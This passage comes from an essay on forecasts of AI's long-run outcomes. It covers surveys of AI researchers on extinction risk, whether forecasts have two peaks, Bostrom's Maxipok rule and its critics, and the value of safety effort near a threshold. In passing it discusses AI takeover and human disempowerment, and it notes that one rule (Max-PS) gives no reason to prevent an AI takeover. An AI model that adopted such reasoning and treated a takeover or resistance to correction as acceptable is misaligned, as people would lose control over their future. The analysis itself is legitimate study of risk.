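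People could weaken these links by keeping ownership of AI companies widely spread, protecting elections from AI-generated propaganda, or requiring human consent for major decisions. Many democracies already limit how far wealth can buy political power, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for existing institutions. But such limits depend on voters and officials still having enough influence to defend them, and a country that keeps people involved may fall behind one that doesn't.

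Kulveit and co-authors expect the loss of human influence to become effectively irreversible and call this an existential catastrophe. How much value would remain depends on what the economy and the state do once they no longer depend on people. They might provide comfortable lives for everyone as a by-product that uses few resources, spend nearly all resources on competition that benefits nobody, or let people die out. Permanent disempowerment could therefore lead to a range of outcomes too, though most of them would probably have little value if good futures only happen when someone aims for them.

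## What surveys and forecasts say about extreme outcomes

The bimodal view would gain some support if people who work on AI mostly expected either a wonderful future or a disastrous one. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

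In one question reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

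*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median probabilities survey respondents gave to five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to only 80% because each median was taken separately, so perhaps nobody gave that exact set of answers. The medians have a single peak, at "on balance good".

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, and that 38% of them gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The average combined probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes was slightly lower than in 2022.

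The answers also depend on which researchers take part. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an older survey, now available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), with nearly the same five options. Participants from a conference on artificial general intelligence gave an average of 28% to "extremely good" and 25% to "on balance good", while researchers on a list of the 100 most cited in AI gave 20% and 40%.

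### The direct question about extinction

AI Impacts ran its latest survey wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

The most quoted result comes from a different question, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%.

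A single probability of disaster can't show whether a forecast has two peaks, because it leaves out the futures in which the disaster doesn't happen. Two people may both say 10%, yet one might expect something close to the best feasible future if disaster is avoided, while the other might expect anything from mild disappointment to utopia.

Respondents also give higher answers to the direct question than to the one with five outcomes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed 1,321 answers to the direct question from the 2023 wave and found a mean of 16.2%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad". The wording may explain part of the gap. Some respondents may also think that humanity could still live quite well without power, so they would include permanent disempowerment when answering the direct question but not count it as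 "extremely bad".

### How disagreement can look like two peaks

Suppose a survey has only two respondents, a confident optimist and a confident pessimist. Each respondent's forecast has one peak and gives a 1% chance to the outcome the other thinks most likely.

| Outcome | Optimist | Pessimist | Simple average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 16.5% |
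| On balance good | 35% | 2% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 12% | 12% | 28% |
| On balance bad | 2% | 35% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| Extremely bad | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 16.5% |

If two people expect opposite extremes, the simple average of their forecasts has a peak at each end, although neither person's own forecast does. The average would be the same if both people held that two-peaked forecast, so readers can't tell from a published average whether people disagree about which extreme will happen or each expect an extreme but are unsure which.

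With individual answers, researchers can measure the difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* lists the outcomes with scores from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. If these scores are a fair measure of distance, then

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average scores.

In the example, the optimist's average score is 1.31 and the pessimist's is −1.31. The total variance is 2.41, of which 0.69 comes from the uncertainty within each forecast and 1.72 (71%) comes from disagreement between the two. If both people had held the averaged forecast, none of the variance would have come from disagreement.

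The simple average, with its two peaks, is still the right forecast for a reader who thinks that one of the two people is right but has no idea which. A reader who thinks that each person has some of the relevant evidence might instead multiply the two probabilities for each outcome, take the square root and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The last column of the table shows the result, which has a single hump in the middle. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that combining the survey's forecasts of dates also requires judgement calls.

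### What individual answers show

Few real respondents resemble the two in the example. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least 5% to "extremely bad", about a third of everyone surveyed. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good". The average therefore covers both extremes partly because most respondents' own forecasts do, and partly because respondents disagree.

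But a wide forecast need not have two peaks. Someone who answers 5%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 5% gives some probability to both extremes but 90% to the outcomes between them. The 64% is therefore an upper limit on the share of respondents with a peak at each extreme. If we also require the smaller peak to hold at least 10% of a person's probability, the limit falls to 38%, because at most 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability that high.

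AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts how every respondent in the 2016 and 2022 survey waves divided probability among five outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows 800 randomly chosen answers from 2023. Readers can use these answers to count how many people gave each extreme a higher probability than any outcome in between. That count would show whether individual researchers expect extremes as the survey describes them, but not whether they would accept Dichotomy.

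AI models can make opinion look more united than it is. Kauk asked 241 language models the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers in the 2023 wave. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The 241 answers are therefore not independent judgements, and someone who asked only a chatbot would not learn how much researchers disagree.

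### Can these researchers represent informed opinion?

The response rate was 10%, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. If the other 90% would have given an average of 5% on the direct question, the average for everyone invited would be about 6%, not 18%. They might equally have given higher answers. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

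Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 wave. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk, and that some require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who doubt that such machines will ever exist are then answering about a world they don't expect. A forecast of the actual future would also have to include the probability that the machines arrive and what would happen if they don't.

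People answering the outcome question might have chosen "extremely bad" for things much less serious than extinction, so in the 2022 wave AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction directly. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that their estimates were also very high, and concludes that the earlier figures weren't just exaggerated fears of lesser disasters.

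### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, known as LEAP, along with members of the public and forecasters with strong records. Many of its questions are about how fast AI will progress. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. That forecast is compatible with any kind of long-run future.

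A LEAP question about scenarios for 2030 is more directly about outcomes, but its result is easy to misread. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the institute corrected its report after readers objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, not that the scenario had a 23% chance of happening. An expert could answer 23% because they were certain that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose it, or because they saw a 23% chance that all of them would and otherwise none would.

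In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, as relayed by Insider.gr, calls the institute's polls the best attempt at forecasting it knows of. Bloomberg's own view was that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would be among the worst events in history, but survivors might rebuild and still reach a very good future.

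Other studies cover less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts, who judged 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and an economy can recover from that within a few years. The experts spread their probability over both catastrophic and middling levels of harm, which is evidence of graded expectations, but only about harm in the next few years. IDM also reports that an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

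Some polls don't ask for probabilities. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to pick one description of AI's long-run effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% chose a very or fairly good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. These percentages are shares of respondents. Someone who sees a 40% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of utopia has to pick one answer, so the poll doesn't record that they consider both extremes likely.

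### The Dallas Fed's chart

A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas is probably the starkest picture of extreme outcomes from an official institution. Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr published it in June 2025 and revised their article in November. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* describes four lines for American income per person up to 2050. One rises almost vertically towards a world without scarcity, and another, labelled "extinction", falls to zero. In a scenario between these extremes, AI adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

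The two extreme lines come from the idea of a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and causes rapid, unpredictable change. The benign line, which the Dallas Fed article calls hypothetical, shows a future where machines eventually produce everything people need. The other shows a future where machines turn against people and humanity dies out.

The chart shows scenarios without their probabilities. Wynne and Derr drew only a few possibilities, so the wide gaps between the lines aren't evidence that middling outcomes are unlikely. Their central forecast was far less dramatic. Thornhill reports in *Who's right about AI* that they expected AI might raise trend growth in income per person to 2.1% a year for ten years, which they called "not trivial but not earth shattering either". That is an extra 0.3 percentage points a year, which would leave people only about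 3% richer by the end of the decade than they would otherwise have been.

Income is also a poor measure of the future's value, and the chart stops in 2050, though nearly all the value of a long future would come later.

### From good and bad to shares of the best

The AI Impacts categories don't measure value as a share of the best feasible future either. Suppose the optimist, who gave 85% to the two good outcomes, has common-sense utopia in mind. Depending on the moral view, that person has put most of their probability on futures worth either nearly as much as the best feasible one or close to nothing. The survey answers are the same in both cases.

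The worst category causes a similar problem because it includes both extinction, which is worth 0, and a universe full of suffering, which is worth much less. Respondents also judge the impact of AI rather than the whole future, so someone who expects humanity to die out soon without AI could call a mediocre future "extremely good".

A better survey would first explain the scale based on gambles and ask respondents where they would place common-sense utopia on it. Their answers would show how much they disagree about what is valuable, separately from what they expect to happen.

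Respondents would then divide 100% among bands of value, much as Stein-Perlman did in his own forecast. One band would cover futures worse than extinction, and ten equal bands would cover 0 to 1. Respondents would then answer again, assuming people had made a serious effort to change the outcome, such as an early treaty on how to divide space. This would test the clause in Dichotomy about actions. Someone would come close to accepting Dichotomy if they put at least 80% within 0.1 of either end, with a substantial share at each, and if no such effort moved much probability into the middle.

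Even these answers might depend heavily on wording. In the latest AI Impacts wave, the median year in which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about machines that could do every occupation. Few people have tried to put a number on the whole future, so answers about it could shift even more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning respondents different wordings and publishing every individual's answers.

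## How the shape of the distribution affects what to do

Deciding how to help the long-run future would be much simpler if likely futures came in only two kinds. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), argued that each year's delay in settling the universe prevents an enormous number of happy lives, but that utilitarians should still put safety before speed. Suppose a civilisation could last a billion years once it has spread through space. A year's delay then loses about a billionth of the total, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion.

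He expressed the same priority in a rule called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule compares projects only by how much they reduce that risk. MacAskill and Assadi argue against Dichotomy because they see it as the main defence of Maxipok.

### Survival and the value of survival

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth about 0, the expected value of the future is P × K. Now compare an action x with a baseline b, such as wasting the money:

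change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact.

In one of their examples, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If K_b is 1, the change in expected value is

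(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

The world government therefore does net harm equal to 4% of the value of a surviving future. Someone who follows Maxipok would support it anyway, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

With the same 5% loss, the government would be worth having if it removed a risk above 5%. The example also includes only one century of risk. If terrorists posed a 1% risk in every later century too, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 94%, and accepting the permanent 5% loss would be better.

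MacAskill's illustrative figures show why he cares so much about the second term, K. If P is 0.8 and K is 0.10, raising P by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising K by one point adds 0.008. If K were 0.95, raising P by one point would add 0.0095, slightly more than the 0.008 from raising K by one point. But one may be much harder to raise than the other.

The split between the terms also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that one surviving future in ten is worth 0.91 while the other nine are worth 0.01 each. If every surviving future counts as OK, P is 0.8 and K is 0.10. But if a future worth 0.01 counts as an existential catastrophe, P is 0.08 and K is 0.91. Helping survivors reach an excellent future has the same value either way, but under the second definition it counts as reducing existential risk. So someone who expects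 two clusters and follows Maxipok should care about much more than survival.

### When Maxipok follows from Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi test a precise version of Maxipok. In this version, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact, at least in the decisions with the highest long-run stakes. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

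Dichotomy implies this only with two further assumptions, which they call fairly innocuous. The first is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the lower cluster. The second is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the distance between clusters.

How narrow the clusters must be for Maxipok to hold depends on how much people can change the probability of catastrophe. Stein-Perlman's upper cluster runs from 0.99 to 1. Suppose the probability of avoiding catastrophe, P, is 0.8, and the best available project for reducing the risk lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point. That project adds about 0.001 to expected value. Another project that raises the average value of surviving futures from 0.992 to 0.996 adds about 0.003, three times as much, although every outcome stays inside its cluster. Maxipok could therefore fail even if the forecast had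 two very narrow peaks.

Maxipok could also hold without any peaks if nobody can predictably change K, because every project's trajectory impact would then be zero, however widely the possible futures vary. MacAskill and Assadi point out that persistence scepticism, the view that only extinction has lasting effects, supports a narrower rule than Maxipok. They call this rule Max-PS: maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. AI successors count as part of that civilisation, so Max-PS gives no reason to prevent an AI takeover, even one that killed every human.

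### In defence of a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. One reader of the paper objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, so people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. The reader agreed that some people, at times including Bostrom, write as if almost everyone who wants to do the most good should follow Maxipok, and had also argued against that stronger claim. The world-government case is a good objection to the stronger claim, but one bad recommendation doesn't show that a rule of thumb is useless.

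The reader also wanted critics to give practical advice for finding better actions, not just prove that such actions exist, and to show that people who followed this advice would do better on average than people who followed Maxipok. This is a fair demand, because estimating K means predicting how today's institutions and values will affect the very long run. An estimate for the world government could easily be wrong by more than 5%.

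Beckstead proposed that people should try to improve the world's long-run path in general, not only prevent catastrophes. Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best" and achieves "perfect sterility".

Another reader thought rivals could agree on Maxipok more easily than on anything more ambitious. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. This is a strong reason to base treaties on avoiding catastrophe, but a much weaker reason for a charity or researcher to ignore everything else, since they can study the rights of digital minds without any government's agreement.

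A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objects that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI down might lower the risk, or it might let less careful developers build advanced AI first. But people who want to improve K have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%.

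If P is 80% and K is 10%, expected value is 0.08, and 0.1% of that is 0.00008. An event meets the bar if decisions about it could raise P from 80% to 80.08%, or K from 10% to 10.01%. Decisions about how to divide space could easily meet the bar. If value depends only on the share of space that groups with good values control, raising that share from 30% to 31% increases value by about 3.3%, over thirty times the bar.

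Their examples include the division of space, the rights of digital beings, and the institutions in place when AGI arrives. People could try to delay permanent decisions, for instance through international limits on computing power for AI, a temporary ban on claims to resources in space, or treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. They could also try to improve the decisions by spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies, encouraging moral reflection beforehand, and keeping ideologues and would-be dictators from designing institutions that might last forever.

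The 0.1% bar only partly meets the demand for a better rule. It picks out events where a lot is at stake, but people also need to know which ones they can influence, in which direction to push, and how many others are already working on them. Beckstead had made the same point about extinction, arguing that the greater size of one problem is only weak evidence that people should work on it over a smaller one. The bar is also unreliable if the risk of terrible futures brings the expected value close to zero, because 0.1% of that value would be so small that nearly any decision would pass.

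### How a threshold changes the value of effort

A project's value also depends on how close the world already is to success. Suppose that x measures everything people have done to make the future go well, and that the probability of success is

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − a))).

Here a is the amount of effort that gives an even chance of success, and k sets how sharp the threshold is. The curve's slope is k × p × (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of k/4 at x = a. The table uses k = 1.

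| Effort so far, compared with a | Chance of success | Chance after one more unit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 below | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 4 below | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 2 below | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 0.5 below | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| 2 above | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 5 above | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 |

Each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but this adds little to the probability of success when the odds are very poor. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with a company building insecure drones. A security expert puts the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise another project's chance of success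 from 15% to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large.

Far below the threshold, small contributions achieve more if people combine them. At 4 units below a, one extra unit adds 2.9 points, but four units together add 48, or 12 each. Similarly, one large transfer to the households in Bangladesh could do what a small one could not. Far above the threshold, further safety work adds little, and people might do more good by improving K.

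These conclusions assume that people know where the threshold is. Suppose instead that someone thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 20 units, and that success is certain above it and impossible below it. Each unit of effort within that range then has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. Effort is worth the same throughout the range, so this person has no reason to hold back until the threshold seems near.

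People can also be unsure whether the situation is hopeless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the drone company's original odds are right and a 10% chance that its probability of success is actually 15%. A fivefold improvement in the odds then raises the overall chance of success by about 3.2 percentage points, almost all of it from the more hopeful case. It therefore makes sense to choose actions that would work if things are better than they look.

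*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* suggests looking for real ways to win, known in card games as outs. When the odds are very poor, this might mean spending most of your time searching for new alignment strategies, exceptional researchers or policies that would buy more time. This is different from assuming that things are better than they seem, which the expert in MIRI's dialogue warns against. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.03% probability.

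### If an almost-right future merely loses value

People who think near misses lose most of the future's value, but aren't worse than extinction, should worry most about making permanent choices too early. *Beyond Maxipok* starts from a forecast close to Dichotomy. Like Moorhouse and MacAskill, it says that society is very unlikely to reach a great future by chance. It therefore expects great futures to come from a decision-making process that keeps making good choices, which it calls good reflective governance. A society with such a process would try to protect and improve it, so this state has its own basin of attraction.

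The essay treats entry into that basin as a second goal alongside Maxipok. But if missing it forever would lose most of the future's value, Maxipok already gives reason to pursue that goal, because missing it would be an existential catastrophe.

*Beyond Maxipok* warns against choosing a particular process now, because nobody yet knows what a good one requires. It argues that leaving out something essential is a greater worry than including too much, since people who reflect well can later discard what they don't need. A dictator or an AI with alien aims might reflect carefully and still preserve the wrong values. For now, the essay recommends more truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity across society, and research into what good reflective governance would look like. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* adds that developers should give higher priority to AI systems that help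 people become wiser, cooperate and reflect.

How much risk to accept to gain time depends on K. Suppose that waiting ten years before lock-in would raise K by two percentage points, but that each year of waiting carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. Waiting would then lower P from 0.80 to 0.76. If K rises from 0.10 to 0.12, expected value goes up from 0.080 to 0.091. If K rises from 0.90 to 0.92, expected value goes down from 0.72 to 0.70. Those who think almost-right futures are worth little therefore have more reason to wait. If people also used the ten years to make AI safer, waiting could be worthwhile in both cases.

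### If an almost-right future is worse than extinction

Once some futures are worse than extinction, catastrophes no longer all count as 0. Let H be the probability of such a future, and let it be worth −w. Expected value becomes

P × K − H × w.

Maxipok treats extinction and a universe of suffering alike, because neither is an OK outcome. Bostrom told Beckstead that reducing the probability of futures with negative value was "obviously important", and that the simple concept of existential risk doesn't capture everything a fuller analysis should include.

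The last term makes it more important that AI systems fail safely, for example by switching themselves off when something goes wrong. Suppose an ambitious design has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 0.9 and a 1% chance of leading to one worth −w, and otherwise achieves nothing. A second design has a safe fallback that sometimes stops the AI when nothing is wrong. This lowers the chance of success to 55%, but cuts the chance of the terrible future to 0.1%. The expected values are

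- ambitious design: 0.54 − 0.01w
- design with a fallback: 0.495 − 0.001w

The fallback is worth having if the terrible future is more than five times as bad as the best feasible one is good (w > 5). If near misses only wasted value, w would be 0 and the ambitious design would be better. Yudkowsky's advice to stay far away from any design that could lead to fates worse than death follows the same reasoning.

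An AI that switches itself off as a fallback may let a less careful developer take the lead. A fallback also works only if people notice the failure or build a system that detects it. Trying everything on a small scale first is an easy precaution, and it could have exposed the mistake in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds.

### What both sides would support

Someone who expects graded outcomes has reason to care about making small, lasting improvements as well as preventing disasters. Beckstead thinks this favours broad work, such as improving education, science and political systems, because people can rarely predict which small changes will last. For example, nobody could have foreseen the long-term effects of the life of Jesus. But the long-run benefits of broad work are very hard to estimate.

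Even so, the two sides would agree on many priorities.

| Action | Reason if outcomes have two peaks | Reason if outcomes are graded |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction from AI, war or engineered diseases | It keeps the upper cluster within reach | It preserves whatever value a surviving civilisation would have |
| Keep AI systems open to correction | One uncorrected flaw could lead to the lower cluster | Each flaw that people fix adds some value |
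| Stop any group from seizing permanent power | The group might miss the upper cluster for good | People with better values keep a larger share of resources |
| Make early treaties on space and digital minds expire unless renewed | People have time to find out what the upper cluster requires | People can keep improving the terms |
| Help people reason well about facts and ethics | It makes a wrong turn at a decisive moment less likely | It improves many smaller decisions |

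The first row assumes that survival is good on average, which someone who gives enough weight to futures worse than extinction might deny. Bostrom suggested aiming for a civilisation that people can trust to settle moral questions well when possible and to find fair compromises otherwise, a goal that covers much of the table.

The two sides would still divide money differently. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Dichotomy, with K at 0.95, and a graded view, with K at 0.5. P is 0.8 on both. Raising P by one percentage point is worth 0.0095 on the first view and 0.005 on the second, an average of about 0.007. Raising K by one point is worth 0.008 on the graded view but close to nothing under Dichotomy, an average of 0.004. This person should therefore spend the next pound on improving K if a point of K costs less than about 55% as much as a point of P, and otherwise on preventing catastrophe.
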